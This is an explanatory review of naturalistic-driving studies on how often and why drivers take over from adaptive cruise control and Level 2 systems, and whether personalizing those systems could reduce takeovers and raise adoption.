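# Why driver-assistance takeovers slow adoption of automated driving, and whether personalization can reduce them

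## What a takeover is and what the claim about adoption says

A driver-assistance system controls a car's speed, its steering or both while a human driver supervises and stays responsible. Examples include lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind a slower vehicle. Drivers often take control back from these systems, sometimes for a few seconds and sometimes for the rest of the trip, and each such switch is called a takeover. Some takeovers are necessary because the system cannot handle the situation ahead. Drivers make others because the car, though driving safely, is not driving the way they want. Some researchers think that this mismatch reduces the number of people who use and buy driver-assistance systems, and that fitting the system to the individual driver would reverse the loss.

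Schwager (2026), in *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, describes an ordinary case from a study of Porsche employees' commutes. On a winding country road with a limit of 100 km/h, a car's cruise control, which works partly from map data, slowed to about 80 km/h for one curve and about 70 for the next. The system was working as intended, but the driver pressed the accelerator in the second curve and took it faster. When the driver lifted off, the system resumed and brought the car back up to 100. In a voice note recorded on the spot, the driver said they would have preferred a higher speed in that curve.

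### Levels of automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual terms, including six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A Level 1 system controls either speed or steering, and a Level 2 system controls both at once. At both levels the driver must supervise the system, correct it when it does something inappropriate, and handle the rest of the driving. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within certain conditions, including watching the road. The person in the driver's seat may read a newspaper, but must take over when the car issues a "request to intervene" or when something has obviously broken, such as a tyre. The argument about takeovers and adoption mostly concerns Levels 1 and 2, which cover most systems on sale.

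A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and situations its makers built it to handle. One of SAE International's examples is an adaptive cruise control for freeways with controlled access, in fair weather. Levels and domains apply to features rather than whole cars, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. The same car can have a Level 1 cruise control for country roads and a Level 3 system for traffic jams. The wording of these definitions may still change, since ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to the SAE document, has the status "to be revised".

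SAE International excludes from Levels 1 to 5 any system that only warns the driver or acts briefly, such as automatic emergency braking. It also excludes conventional cruise control, which holds a speed without reacting to traffic. The popular term "advanced driver assistance systems" (ADAS) is much broader and often includes warnings and emergency braking. The number of cars with ADAS may therefore be a poor measure of how many have systems that a driver can take over from.

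### Voluntary and mandatory takeovers

A takeover is driver-initiated when the driver begins it unprompted, and system-initiated when the system requests it or shuts off. System-initiated takeovers are always mandatory, because the system has reached a limit or failed. Driver-initiated takeovers can also be mandatory, such as when a driver brakes for a red light that the cruise control cannot handle, or because the system has missed the car in front. The takeover in the country-road curve was voluntary, because the system could have carried on safely.

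Voluntary takeovers are part of the intended use of Level 1 and 2 systems. In SAE International's account, the driver performs the whole driving task "whenever required or desired", and the system must release control immediately. Some takeovers are harder to classify because they neither correct an error nor reflect a preference about driving style. In pilot drives, Schwager noticed that people new to the system took over unnecessarily because they were unsure what it could handle.

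Here, an "intervention" is a brief takeover by pedal, wheel or cancel button, or a change of the set speed, that the driver makes to alter what the system is doing. Changing the set speed leaves the system in control, so it is not strictly a takeover, but a driver may do it for the same reason as pressing the accelerator.

### How a predictive cruise control chooses its speed

The car in the example had a predictive cruise control, a Level 1 system that sets speed from map data, speed limits, curves and the vehicle ahead. Porsche sells its version as InnoDrive, and the Porsche studies refer to it as a PLDF, for "predictive longitudinal driving function". Schwager considers the equivalents from BMW and Mercedes-Benz highly similar. The system works out three speeds and drives at the lowest of them:

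v = min(v_set, v_curve, v_follow)

The set speed, v_set, is the legal limit unless the driver changes it. The system takes the limit from its map and from a camera that recognises signs, and uses the camera's reading if they disagree. The curve speed, v_curve, is the highest speed at which the car can comfortably take a bend, a turn or a roundabout. The following speed, v_follow, keeps a safe distance to the vehicle ahead. In the example, the set speed was 100 km/h, the curve speed was about 70 and there was no vehicle ahead, so the car drove at 70. It would have driven at 60 behind a lorry doing 60.

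The system also slows down before a lower speed limit so that it passes the sign at exactly the new limit, and it speeds up for a higher limit only after passing the sign. It does not respond to traffic lights or crossing traffic, and it does not overtake or merge, all of which are outside its operational design domain.

Drivers can change what it does in several ways:

- **Accelerator.** If the driver presses harder than the system would, the car speeds up and the system goes passive. It resumes by itself when the driver lifts off.
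- **Brake.** Pressing the brake puts the system on standby, and the driver has to switch it back on with a lever on the steering column.
- **Lever.** The driver can cancel the system, with the same effect as braking, or raise and lower the set speed while the system stays active.

A driver's change to the set speed lasts only until the next speed limit, when the system resets to the legal limit. Someone who wants to drive 3 km/h above every limit has to adjust the speed again after every sign.

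Because the system drives at the lowest of the three speeds, which control makes the car go faster depends on the road. In the 70 km/h curve, raising the set speed from 100 to 110 does nothing, and only the accelerator will get the car through faster. To go slower there, the driver can brake or bring the set speed below 70. On an open straight road, either the accelerator or a higher set speed works. A driver's wish for a bit more speed may therefore appear in the data as a pedal press in one place and a lever movement in another, and a study that counts only pedal presses will miss the lever movements.

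### Satisfaction, trust, uptake and personalization

Satisfaction is how much a driver likes the system after using it. Schwager describes a common questionnaire by van der Laan, Heino and De Waard, in which drivers rate a system on nine five-point scales. Four of the scales, including "pleasant" to "unpleasant" and "irritating" to "likeable", measure satisfaction, and the other five measure usefulness.

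Trust is the driver's willingness to rely on the system under uncertainty. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or infer it from behaviour, such as how often the driver steps in. Trust matters most where a mistake would be dangerous. Schwager leaves it aside because the Porsche system is not meant for critical situations and the participants already knew such systems well.

Uptake means buying a system, subscribing to it, switching it on and continuing to use it. A driver may like the system in a company car but never buy one, or may buy a system and leave it off. Many papers use the term "acceptance" instead, which sometimes means satisfaction with a system and sometimes an intention to use it. Drivers who say they intend to use a system may not go on to buy it.

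Personalization changes a system's behaviour for one driver. In explicit personalization, the driver chooses a setting, such as one of several following distances for adaptive cruise control. In implicit personalization, the system learns from how the driver uses the pedals and the wheel. *A Survey of Personalization for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Hasenjäger, Heckmann and Wersing, 2020) compares the two. Explicit choice leaves drivers feeling in control, but it takes attention and is limited to a few intuitive settings. Implicit learning requires no effort from the driver and allows finer adjustments, but the car may behave in ways the driver does not expect or understand. Explicit choice is also difficult because most drivers do not know which parameters they prefer, according to the literature reviewed in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024).

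### The claim as a chain

The bluntest version of the adoption claim is in *Accelerating the Evolution of Personalized Automated Lane Change through Lesson Learning* (2024), where the lack of personalization is "the primary cause" of low adoption. Products are mostly standardized, the argument goes, and do not match people's driving styles or their expectations of safety, so people hesitate to switch them on. Schrum (2023), in *MAVERIC*, is more careful and treats it as a hypothesis, about autonomous vehicles in this case, that a car whose style resembles the user's own will make that person more willing to use it. Written out in full, with takeovers included, the claim has five steps:

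1. A system behaves the same way for everyone, and this differs from what a particular driver wants.
2. The driver takes over to correct it.
3. Having to take over lowers the driver's satisfaction or trust.
4. Drivers who are less satisfied or less trusting use the system less and are less likely to buy one.
5. A personalized system would behave as the driver wants, so there would be fewer takeovers and less of the harm that follows from them.

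The conclusion can hold even if some of the steps don't. The lane-change paper links the mismatch directly to people not activating the system, with no takeover in between. If that is what usually happens, counting takeovers will miss the most important group, the people who never switch the system on and so never take over from it.

The steps also need different kinds of evidence. To show that a car's behaviour differs from what a driver wants, researchers need evidence of what the driver wants other than the takeover itself. They usually use recordings of the person's own driving. Hasenjäger and colleagues point out that this tacitly assumes that drivers are most comfortable with a style similar to their own. If people want the car to drive more gently than they do, the recordings don't show the style they want.

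To connect takeovers to preferences, researchers need recordings of everyday driving and the drivers' reasons for taking over. A driver may brake for a red light, because the system missed a vehicle, or because the speed feels wrong, and the pedal signal alone may not show which. Not braking is ambiguous too, since people may put up with small annoyances.

Several studies have used a high number of interventions as a sign of dissatisfaction, but Schwager looked for earlier work that proved the connection and found none. Researchers who infer trust from takeovers cannot use the same data to show that takeovers reduce trust, because they have measured only takeovers. Even with a separate questionnaire on trust or satisfaction, a correlation could have several explanations. Intervening may annoy drivers, drivers who already dislike the system may intervene more, or the car's behaviour may cause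 both the interventions and the annoyance. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need experiments that vary how the car drives, and preferably also whether the driver can intervene.

The best evidence on use and purchase would be months of usage logs and records of sales or subscriptions for people whose satisfaction and trust researchers have also measured. Factors other than driving style could also explain whether people use or buy a system. Hasenjäger and colleagues think drivers will use a system only if they find it useful, and that this depends on how it drives, whether it is easy to understand, and whether it annoys them with irrelevant warnings. Price presumably matters too.

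Finally, a test of personalization should have the same people drive a standard and an adapted version, ideally without knowing which is which. The standard version has to be well tuned, because an improvement over a poor default would not show that drivers need individual treatment. Schwager notes that if all drivers wanted to accelerate earlier towards a higher speed limit, the manufacturer could change the system for everybody.

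### Three measures of intervention

Studies measure interventions in three ways. Intervention frequency is the number of interventions per minute, per drive or per distance. Intervention time share is the share of driving time during which an intervention is active. Intervention rate at a place, such as a curve, is the share of passes through it on which the driver intervened. This rate excludes passes on which the driver could not intervene, such as those behind a slow lorry, where pressing the accelerator could be dangerous.

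Suppose two drivers, Anna and Ben, each make the same 20-minute trip on five mornings, or 100 minutes in all. Over the five trips, Anna presses the accelerator 30 times, for 10 seconds each time. Ben never touches a pedal, but once every morning he raises the set speed on a straight stretch and keeps it there for 8 minutes. On one morning, both are stuck behind a lorry in a certain curve. Anna accelerates through that curve on three of the other four mornings, and Ben on none.

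| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention frequency | 0.3 per minute | 0.05 per minute |
| Intervention time share | 5% | 40% |
| Intervention rate at the curve | 75% | 0% |

Anna intervenes six times as often as Ben, but Ben's interventions are active for eight times as long. To adapt to Anna at this particular curve, a system would have to learn that she reacts to it nearly every time she can, which neither figure shows.

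Schwager uses "intervention rate" for all three quantities in different chapters of the same thesis, so percentages from different chapters may measure different things. Frequency also depends on where one intervention ends and the next begins. If a driver briefly presses the accelerator three times in a single roundabout, the car's data contain three interventions. Schwager merges them into one because they follow closely on each other and serve the same purpose. A study that didn't merge them would report a higher frequency for identical driving.

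## How often drivers take over in everyday driving

Data loggers in ordinary cars have recorded many thousands of takeovers since the mid-2000s, first with adaptive cruise control and later with Level 2 systems. Takeovers are frequent, and drivers start most of them. Many happen because the driver is leaving the motorway, turning at a junction or stopping for a red light, which has little to do with how the car drives. For the rest, the logs record in detail what the car and the driver did, but researchers have had to infer why the driver took over.

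### Adaptive cruise control

The Dutch road authority, Rijkswaterstaat, ran an early field test in 2006. It put 20 cars with adaptive cruise control and lane departure warning into normal traffic for five months, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Dutch Field Operational Test experience with "The Assisted Driver"* (2008). Schwager, who reviews the later analyses of the data, reports 19 drivers. They had the cruise control on for more than 40% of their driving time on highways, 22% on secondary roads and 4% in towns.

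Pauwelussen and Minderhoud examined the takeovers in this test that happened between 70 and 130 km/h. Drivers began about 80% of them with the accelerator and 20% with the brake. Viti, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2008), in *Driving behavior interaction with ACC*, also used the Dutch data, but they counted deactivations. Drivers braked lightly in 65 to 70% of these, did not brake in 20 to 25%, and braked hard in 5 to 10%, as Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2017) report in *Resuming manual control or not?* The two results are compatible because pressing the accelerator overrides cruise control without switching it off, so a count of deactivations misses most of the takeovers in the first analysis.

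Pauwelussen and co-authors inferred four motives from the speeds and gaps in the data: drivers changed speed before changing lanes, switched the system off to avoid overtaking on the wrong side, opened or closed a gap when another vehicle was merging, or stepped in when the system could not brake or accelerate hard enough. The merging cases look most like a matter of driving style. All four motives are the analysts' interpretation, because nobody asked the drivers why they took over.

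Varotto and colleagues collected their own data on the A99 motorway in Munich in 2015. Twenty-three BMW employees, none of whom had helped develop the cruise control, each drove the same 35.5 km once at peak hours and used the system as they saw fit. The analysis excludes lane changes and covers the roughly six and a half hours when the system was on and another vehicle was ahead. In that time, the drivers switched the system off 55 times and overrode it with the accelerator 106 times, or about one takeover every two and a half minutes.

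Three quarters of the overrides happened while the car was slowing down, and almost half happened within seven seconds of the driver switching the system on. When drivers switched it off, they were usually still gaining on the vehicle ahead. In 86% of these cases, the gap was longer than the one they had set, so most drivers switched the system off before it had finished closing the gap.

The number of takeovers ranged from zero for some drivers to 26 for one. Traffic differed from drive to drive, but when Varotto and colleagues accounted for the traffic situation in a statistical model, some drivers were still more likely to take over than others. This is mildly encouraging for personalization. But each person drove only once, so the differences might reflect how people drove that day rather than a lasting preference.

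Some takeovers are safety actions, which personalization should not remove. Xiong and Boyle, whose study Varotto and colleagues summarize, examined moments when cruise control slowed the car automatically and grouped them by risk. Drivers braked in 56% of near-crashes, 42% of conflicts and 7% of low-risk cases. A personalized system that made drivers less ready to brake in near-crashes or conflicts would be harmful, even if it reduced takeovers overall.

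### Super Cruise and Autopilot

Much of the evidence on Level 2 takeovers comes from the Advanced Vehicle Technology study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By 2019 it had recorded 122 drivers in 29 cars, 23 of them Teslas, over about 823,000 km. Data loggers in the cars store video from inside and outside the car, its position, and signals from its internal data network, including whether the assistance is on.

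Gershon and colleagues (2021) analyzed recordings of 14 people who each spent a month driving a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain multi-lane highways. The drivers covered more than 35,000 km and had Super Cruise on for about 40% of their highway distance. Schwager reports 2,610 takeovers, of which drivers initiated 84% and the system 16%. But the thesis's counts for each type of driver-initiated takeover add up to 2,332, or 89% of the total, so the exact share is uncertain.

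In 44% of the driver-initiated takeovers, the car dropped from Super Cruise to adaptive cruise control, mainly because the driver changed lanes by hand or pressed the accelerator. In the other 56%, the driver switched to manual driving, 39% from cruise control alone and 17% (399 takeovers) directly from Super Cruise.

Two annotators sorted these 399 full disengagements using a standard model of the driving task:

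- **Strategic** (31.6%): the takeover involved longer-term planning.
- **Maneuver** (11.8%): it was part of a tactical maneuver.
- **Control** (56.4%): the driver briefly reacted to something in the surroundings.

The share of maneuvers is low partly because the car usually dropped only to cruise control when drivers overtook or merged, so the annotators never saw those cases. The control category is too broad to isolate preferences, since it could include both drivers who brake for a hazard and drivers who brake because the car feels too fast.

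*Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) compared eight men driving with Super Cruise and eight driving with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. It counted a takeover only if it followed at least ten seconds of assisted driving and led to at least ten seconds of manual driving, which left 214 takeovers for Super Cruise and 525 for Autopilot. An algorithm then grouped the takeovers by how the vehicle moved in the ten seconds after the driver took over, starting with each takeover as its own group and repeatedly merging the most similar groups.

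In the largest group, 467 "normal" takeovers, the car was traveling at about 63 mph and its speed and steering changed little afterwards. In 171 cases the driver slowed down strongly, and in 54 they accelerated strongly. Another 32 combined braking with a lot of steering, and Yang and colleagues call these evasive maneuvers. They happened at low speeds, averaging 12 mph with Super Cruise and 18 mph with Autopilot, generally behind other vehicles. The last 14, all with Autopilot, were swerves to the right.

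Yang and colleagues also found that, with both systems, about four in ten takeovers came less than a minute before the car reached a link road or a smaller road. For Super Cruise, the exit was on average 14.5 seconds away in the braking group and 30 seconds away in the normal group. Many of these drivers were probably leaving the highway, and changing how the system drives would not prevent those takeovers. The normal takeovers without an exit are harder to interpret. A driver who switches the system off at 63 mph and carries on much as before may dislike how it drives, expect a problem ahead, or feel like driving.

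Schwager cites *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) for the argument that driver-initiated takeovers are more common on real roads than system-initiated ones, even though most research is about the latter. A follow-up, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, used 290 driver-initiated disengagements, none of them in a critical situation, and found that drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. This makes takeovers harder to use as a sign of dissatisfaction, because a driver looking elsewhere may not notice behaviour they would otherwise correct.

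The number of takeovers also depends on how easily a system switches off. In about 97 hours of driving by two Tesla drivers, even small steering movements and speed changes disengaged Autopilot, according to *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022). A slight correction may therefore count as a takeover in one car but not in another whose system stays on. Drivers also don't always use a feature that would save them a takeover. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) covers 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers, who changed lanes by hand more often than they let the car do it.

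### Takeovers in 99 car models

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a newer public dataset that covers far more drivers and cars, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each takeover has a 20-second clip of road video and vehicle signals, centred on the moment the system switched off. The recordings come from cars with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers recorded some while driving around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the others. In about two thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and openpilot only recorded.

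Wang and Zhou labelled each clip by what the car was visibly doing:

| Situation | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping its lane or following a vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a light, sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

Three in five takeovers accompanied a turn, a stop or a lane change. Most systems cannot make junction turns or stop for signs, so a large share of these takeovers are mandatory and would remain however well the car matched the driver's style. Takeovers that drivers make out of preference are more likely to be in the first row, along with reactions to danger and system errors. The boundaries between categories are approximate. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

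The analysis of driver behaviour uses 6,206 manually confirmed cases of lane keeping or following. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, since braking usually switches a system off almost at once. In the other third, the driver began to brake or steer when the system disengaged or afterwards. The system did not necessarily disengage on its own in these cases, because the driver may have pressed the cancel button first and the logs do not always identify the cause.

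### Closing in on the vehicle ahead

Wang and Zhou measure how urgent an approach is by time-to-collision, the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. With a gap *s* and a closing speed *c*, it is

time-to-collision = s / c

A car that is 30 m behind another and 10 m/s faster has a time-to-collision of 3 seconds. The inverse, closing speed divided by gap (c / s), is 0.33 per second. It measures looming, the way an object seems to grow as a driver approaches it. Looming rises when the car closes faster or the gap shrinks, and earlier research indicates that people use it to decide when and how hard to brake.

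Time-to-collision often kept falling after the driver took over. Of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, 78.5% had a lower minimum time-to-collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five. In takeovers with braking, average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

The reason is partly mechanical. Light braking reduces the closing speed, but the gap is shrinking in the meantime. If *b* is how much harder the car brakes than the vehicle ahead, time-to-collision changes at a rate of

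−1 + s·b / c²

In the example, braking 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead gives −0.4, so time-to-collision still falls by 0.4 seconds per second. It rises only when *b* exceeds c² / s, which is 3.3 m/s² here. The result therefore does not show that drivers made the situation worse by taking over. Wang and Zhou note that they cannot tell from their data what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

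The researchers separately reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, chosen for signs such as hard braking or a time-to-collision under 2 seconds. In 43% the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 11% another vehicle had suddenly cut in. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the recorded signals omitted a vehicle visible in the video, included it late, or did not match it. The system may have failed to detect the vehicle properly, but the recordings are not enough to confirm this. Because the researchers selected dangerous cases, these percentages don't show how common such events are in everyday driving.

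Wang and Zhou then asked whether drivers take over when the system brakes less than a person would. They fitted a standard car-following formula to 822 cases in which the driver had just taken over and continued behind the same vehicle. Leaving out a delay of about a third of a second, it gives

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × looming

where *v* is the car's speed in m/s and *s* is in metres. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), 30 m behind a vehicle and closing at 5 m/s, the formula gives braking of about 2.7 m/s². Twice the looming would give twice the braking.

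The researchers applied this formula to the period before takeover. They started a simulated driver where the real car had been one second earlier, let it respond to the vehicle ahead, and compared the looming for the two at the end of that second. If looming was greater for the real car, they called the difference "excess looming". An excess of 0.01 per second is small. With a gap of 30 m, it means the real car is closing about 0.3 m/s faster than the simulated driver.

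Across 1,887 approaches, 308 of which ended in disengagement within three seconds, each additional 0.01 of excess looming raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20% (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 31%). However, adding excess looming to a model that already included speed, closing speed and looming improved prediction only slightly. The model ranked a moment before disengagement above another moment 76.5% of the time, up from 75.6%.

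This is some of the best evidence in the logs that drivers take over when the car behaves differently from how people drive, but it is weaker evidence for personalization. The formula describes the average response of many drivers, so the system may need to brake earlier for everybody. It is also based on people who had just decided to intervene, who may have braked harder than they would on a normal approach.

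### Takeovers per hour and per kilometre

A takeover rate requires a record of all the driving, including the parts without takeovers. ADAS-TO consists of clips around takeovers, so it cannot supply one. The other studies allow rough calculations:

| Data | Drivers | Driving covered | Takeovers | Average spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, Munich | 23 | 6.5 hours, system on and following a vehicle | 161 | 2.4 minutes |
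| Super Cruise, Gershon and colleagues | 14 | Over 35,000 km, all driving | 2,610 | about 13 km |
| Super Cruise, Yang and colleagues | 8 | 201 hours, all driving | 214 | 56 minutes |
| Autopilot, Yang and colleagues | 8 | 477 hours, all driving | 525 | 55 minutes |

The more than 20-fold difference between the first and last rows does not show how much better Autopilot matched its drivers, because the studies measured takeovers differently. The Munich figure comes from peak-hour traffic, includes every accelerator press that overrode the system, and counts only the time the system was on. Yang and colleagues left out takeovers followed by less than ten seconds of manual driving, and their hours include driving with the system off, when no takeover is possible. The Gershon total includes takeovers by the system and switches down to cruise control.

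None of these studies gives a distance between interventions for the current Level 2 systems that drive on city streets in the US and China. The older figures are a poor guide to these systems because most of that driving was on highways, which don't have the junctions and pedestrians of a city.

Any such figure would depend on who collected it. Volunteers who record their own drives are probably more enthusiastic than the average owner. They may tolerate more odd behaviour from the system, or they may look for difficult situations to test, so the direction of the bias is unclear. A manufacturer can collect data from all its customers, but it chooses what to count. If it publishes only interventions that prevented a crash, it will report a much longer distance between takeovers than someone who counts every press of the accelerator, and it will leave out the preference-driven takeovers that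 matter for personalization. Tracking change over time within one dataset, with the same roads and definition of a takeover, would be more informative than comparing companies.

### Motive, satisfaction and people who leave the system off

A pedal signal does not show why a driver took over. Schwager therefore criticizes the Dutch and MIT analyses, in which researchers classified the takeovers afterwards without labels from the drivers.

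Logs do not measure satisfaction either. The person in Munich who overrode the cruise control 26 times may have been annoyed by it or considered pressing the accelerator a normal part of using it. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by asking drivers, which is why studies of drivers' stated reasons are important to the argument.

People who rarely or never switch the system on are the least visible group. In the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, 120 people each borrowed a car with Level 2 features for four weeks. They had both speed and steering control active for 70,384 of the 216,585 miles they drove, or about a third. Some of the other miles must have been on roads where the features did not work well, and some drivers may not have wanted to use them. If personalization persuaded someone who had left the system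 off to start using it, the number of takeovers would go up.

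## The reasons drivers give for taking over, and how satisfied they are

The most direct way to find out why a driver took over is to ask at the time. Schwager found no earlier dataset of everyday driving that included drivers' own reasons, and had Porsche employees record such a dataset on their commutes. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) reports the first results, and Schwager's 2026 thesis gives the final counts. More than half of the interventions came from personal preference, and most of these made the car go faster. Drivers who intervened more often were also less satisfied, but the study could not show that intervening caused the dissatisfaction, and the sample is too small to show which interventions matter most.

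### A week of commutes with spoken reasons

Twenty-six people took part, all from Porsche's driver assistance department. Only employees with special driver training may use the company's test cars, and Schwager excluded anyone who had helped develop the cruise control. Participants had to know the system already and could not commute mostly by motorway. Technical faults made four people's data unusable, and Schwager dropped another five because their spoken notes were poor or they had not followed the instructions. That left 17 drivers, none of them over 50.

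Each person commuted for a week, usually eight or ten trips, in a test car with the production version of Porsche's predictive cruise control. Schwager asked the drivers to use it as much as possible, but to take over whenever they thought it necessary. After each intervention they handed control back, tapped a phone on the windscreen and said what they had done, in what situation and why. If the reason was a preference, they also said what the car should have done instead. Schwager had drivers speak freely instead of choosing from a menu because speaking distracts less than a complicated touchscreen and does not limit the possible reasons in advance.

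An annotator then turned the recordings into labels, adding a new label whenever the existing ones did not fit. This produced 164 combinations, which Schwager grouped into 55 intentions, 14 general situations and 4 main reasons. When a driver had forgotten to record a note, the annotator still labelled the intervention if the reason was obvious from the car's data. About 3% of interventions remained unexplained.

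### One intervention every 100 seconds

The final dataset contains 3,347 interventions over 92.8 hours and 4,334 km. In 2,438 of them the driver used a pedal or cancelled the system, and in 909 the driver changed the set speed. On average, drivers intervened once every 100 seconds, or every 1.3 km. Excluding set-speed changes, they intervened once every 2.3 minutes, which is close to the 2.4 minutes in the Munich cruise-control study, although that study covered only motorway driving behind another vehicle.

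Schwager reports a slightly higher frequency, 0.64 per minute, probably because this figure averages the rates of individual drivers or drives, so a short commute counts as much as a long one. For example, if one driver intervenes 10 times in 10 minutes and another 10 times in 50 minutes, their rates are 1.0 and 0.2 per minute, which average 0.6. Together, though, they intervened 20 times in 60 minutes, or 0.33 per minute. The higher average in the Porsche data suggests that people with less driving time intervened more per minute.

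The 2024 paper reports the same hours and distance but 3,335 interventions instead of 3,347, and 165 drives instead of 158. None of the main results depends on these differences.

Drivers would probably intervene less with other systems, or in private use of this one. Schwager chose the Porsche system partly because experts had said in interviews that drivers intervene in it a lot. The participants also used it almost everywhere, including in towns, where they drove 26% of the distance. Several wrote afterwards that it was unsuited to dense urban traffic, so owners might leave it off there.

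People made fewer preference interventions on their first drive than on later ones. Schwager compared each of the first eight drives with the same driver's average on the others, and only the first differed significantly (p = 0.02). With eight comparisons, the chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck is roughly 15%. But the annotator had noticed the pattern before Schwager tested it, and it makes sense that people watch a system for a while before correcting it. A study that records only one drive per person may therefore count too few of these interventions.

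### Four main reasons

The drivers' reasons fall into four groups:

| Reason | Interventions | Share of total | Normalized share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 1,917 | 57.3% | 53.4% |
| Outside the operational design domain | 798 | 23.8% | 27.5% |
| Wrong input data | 401 | 12.0% | 12.7% |
| Other | 231 | 6.9% | 6.5% |

For the normalized share, Schwager calculated the percentage of each driver's interventions that had a given reason and averaged these percentages over the 17 drivers. This prevents drivers with long commutes or a habit of intervening from dominating the result. Preference has a smaller share after normalization because the drivers who intervened most made a larger proportion of their interventions out of preference. The 2024 paper has nearly the same normalized shares: 53.7% for preference, 27.7% for situations outside the domain and 12.3% for wrong data.

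Interventions outside the system's operating domain mostly involved other traffic. Drivers made mandatory interventions to brake for red lights 195 times, to give way at turns, roundabouts and narrow streets several hundred times, and to restart the system by hand after long stops.

The third group of takeovers is also mandatory, because the driver was correcting a system error. In 189 cases the system had the wrong speed limit or other wrong map information. In 212 it misjudged which vehicle to follow, sometimes slowing for a car that had already turned off the road or was parked at the roadside. In 86 cases, almost one per hour of driving, it did not detect the vehicle ahead. These drivers knew the system well and were watching the road, but an inattentive driver might not have braked in time.

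The last group consists mainly of missing notes and accidents, such as knocking the lever.

Schwager concludes that adjusting the system to drivers' preferences could halve the number of interventions. Eliminating every preference intervention would leave 1,430, or one every four minutes. Even with perfect personalization, drivers would still have to intervene often on these roads unless Porsche also improved the system's sensors and maps and enabled it to handle traffic lights and junctions.

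### Most drivers wanted to go faster

The next table divides the preference interventions by situation and by what the driver did. Apart from the counts, the figures are normalized shares of all interventions, so they add up to about 53%. "Pedal" includes a few cases where the driver cancelled the system.

| Situation | Count | Faster, by lever | Faster, by pedal | Slower, by lever | Slower, by pedal |
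|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on straight roads | 968 | 17.7% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Speed in curves, turns and roundabouts | 458 | – | 10.0% | – | 4.3% |
| Timing at a change of speed limit | 366 | 0.3% | 9.8% | – | – |
| Strength of acceleration | 79 | – | 2.3% | – | – |
| Following another vehicle | 46 | – | 1.5% | – | under 0.1% |

After normalization, about 85% of the preference interventions made the car go faster, accelerate harder or keep its speed for longer. The main exception was turning at junctions, where drivers wanted to go slower about as often as faster. In roundabouts they pressed the accelerator 190 times and braked 12 times.

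Drivers used the lever for 42% of the preference interventions, and counting only pedal presses would have missed these. Lever movements were also easier to interpret, because about nine in ten set-speed changes came from preference, compared with fewer than half of the pedal interventions.

Many of these interventions took the car above the speed limit. On straight roads, drivers raised the set speed 703 times and pressed the accelerator 147 times, and Schwager and colleagues describe both as going above the legal speed. Another 206 times, drivers sped up before reaching the sign for a higher limit, which normally also means speeding because the system already drives at the limit on an open road. These three groups make up 55% of the preference interventions. Drivers who delayed slowing down for a lower limit may also have exceeded it. A system that did what these drivers wanted would have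 to break the speed limit regularly, and whether a manufacturer can offer that is partly a legal question.

The number of interventions overstates the number of separate preferences. Because the set speed resets at every new limit, a driver who wants to go slightly faster may intervene at each sign. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that the driving function also does not retain corrections from one day to the next. A setting that kept a fixed offset from the limit, a very simple form of explicit personalization, might remove many of the 703 set-speed increases without any learning.

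The drivers did not all want the same thing. Schwager and colleagues report that two of the 17 never raised the set speed above the limit, and only three ever lowered it below the limit. Five drivers made more than half of the early accelerations towards a higher limit, and six made more than 80% of the interventions to slow down later for a lower one. Schwager and colleagues see these differences as evidence that the system needs individual adjustment. The evidence is suggestive, but everyone drove a different route, and a driver whose commute has few speed limit changes has few chances to override how the car handles them. Schwager later used the same recordings to examine whether each driver wanted the same change at the same place every day.

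In their written comments, drivers commonly called the system rigid and machine-like. They found its speeds too cautious, but its acceleration and braking at new speed limits too strong. Many would have liked to drive slightly faster but change speed more gently. Some missed coasting towards a lower limit, since the system always uses the brakes. A system that learned only that these drivers often press the accelerator might drive more aggressively in general, which could annoy them too.

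Some of the preferences concerned other people on the road. Drivers often complained that the car slowed early and hard for a lower speed limit while the surrounding traffic slowed gradually, which made them feel like an obstacle. Drivers who press the accelerator in this situation may be thinking more of the car behind them than of their own comfort. If so, nearly all drivers might welcome the same correction to how the car slows down.

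### Why so few interventions concerned the gap

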